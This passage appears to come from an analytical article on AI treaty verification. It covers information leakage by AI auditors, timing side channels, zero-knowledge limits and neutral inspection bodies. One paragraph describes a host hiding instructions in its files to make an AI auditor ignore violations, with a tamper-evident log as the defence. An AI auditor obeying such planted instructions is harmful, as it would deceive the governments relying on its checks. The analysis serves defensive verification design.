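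Daley wants agreements to meet a requirement he calls "filterability". The inspected state should be able to verify what a monitoring channel collected, what the other side kept and what it disclosed, instead of relying on a promise to ignore secrets. Experts would also have to test how much the channel would leak if someone asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other data. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), takes nearly the opposite approach, because its technical body could not withhold relevant information from Washington or Beijing.

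Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He sees it only as a demonstration of a method, because success on small tasks does not show that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile state. He also accepts that no treaty can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

### Small answers add up

One way to measure leakage is in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, uses bits to set a limit. An AI auditor in a secure enclave reads a company's private files and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Four possible answers carry at most 2 bits each, so a session of 40 questions can leak at most

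40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits.

A large model's weights contain trillions of bits, so nobody could copy them this way. Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers and reports that it could distinguish the right code from the wrong.

But a limit on the amount of information does not limit its value. If the files contained the location of a secret site, 40 true-or-false answers could narrow it down to about 460 square metres anywhere on Earth. A single answer could reveal that a company was working for the navy. The 80-bit limit also covers only one session. In theory, three sessions could expose 240 bits of a 256-bit encryption key, and a fourth could expose the rest.

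A treaty could set an overall limit across all sessions and restrict questions to agreed subjects. The AI auditor would also need protection from the host, which could hide instructions in its files telling the auditor to ignore violations. Rowstron's system does not prevent this, but it keeps a tamper-evident record of the files the auditor read, so investigators could find the hidden instructions later.

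Even true and relevant answers reveal more over time. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies systems that produce a written record for an overseer to check. It finds that, under some conditions, the record stays accurate but its disclosures grow at least in proportion to its length, until little remains to learn. Shorter records or less precise reporting might limit disclosure, but either could also make compliance harder to judge.

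The timing of answers can also reveal secrets. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that a commercial AI service ran its model correctly, lists what outsiders can still see, including response times, the length of the model's hidden reasoning, model updates and outages. Customers of today's services already see much of this, but a rival government could use it to follow a company's schedule.

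Rowstron suggests taking the same time over every answer, for example 20 minutes. A treaty could require compliance reports on fixed dates, so that their timing revealed nothing. But a large data centre could exceed a strict training limit within hours, and a report a month later would be too late to stop anyone from copying the model.

Stored data is a longer-term risk, because better software may find things in it that nobody can see today. Deleting the data after each check would reduce the risk, and Amodo is working on ways to wipe a computer's memory. But the inspecting side might need the data later to prove a violation. Commitments are a reasonable compromise, because the host keeps the files and the inspecting side keeps only the strings. In a dispute, the host would have to produce files that match the strings. If it had deleted the files, the inspecting side would at least know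 that something was missing.

### When a check needs a person

Some checks can't be done by a computer alone. For example, it may take an expert or an experiment to determine whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can make every check of this kind zero-knowledge.

The proof uses an enormous table of random zeros and ones. The host claims to know a row that contains only zeros and wants to prove it without revealing which row. A dishonest host could pick any row and act as if it were all zeros. The inspector can detect this only by looking up entries in that row of the real table, and so learns which row the host picked. Similarly, a laboratory cannot test a secret molecule without receiving it.

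The proof rules out privacy for only some checks that rely on an expert, and Chiesa and colleagues describe a way around the problem. The expert or laboratory signs each answer, and the host uses the signed answers to build a proof of compliance that reveals nothing else to the inspecting side. But the expert still sees the questions, and both governments have to trust him to answer honestly and protect his signing key. His government might question him when he gets home, as governments questioned UN inspectors returning from Iraq.

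Countries in two-party agreements have nearly always inspected each other, according to Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, so there is little precedent for a neutral body between two rivals. A neutral data centre would also be an extremely attractive target for spies, because it would handle both countries' most sensitive AI files. UNSCOM's camera relays probably carried hidden American antennas for years without its leaders knowing.

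The two governments could reduce the danger by splitting the decryption keys, so that no corrupt employee could open the files alone, and by having guards from both countries watch the building. Harack and colleagues also suggest running two verification systems in parallel, one based on the AI chips and the other on network devices, so that a flaw in one would not ruin both. That would make a false result less likely but also give spies a second system to break into.
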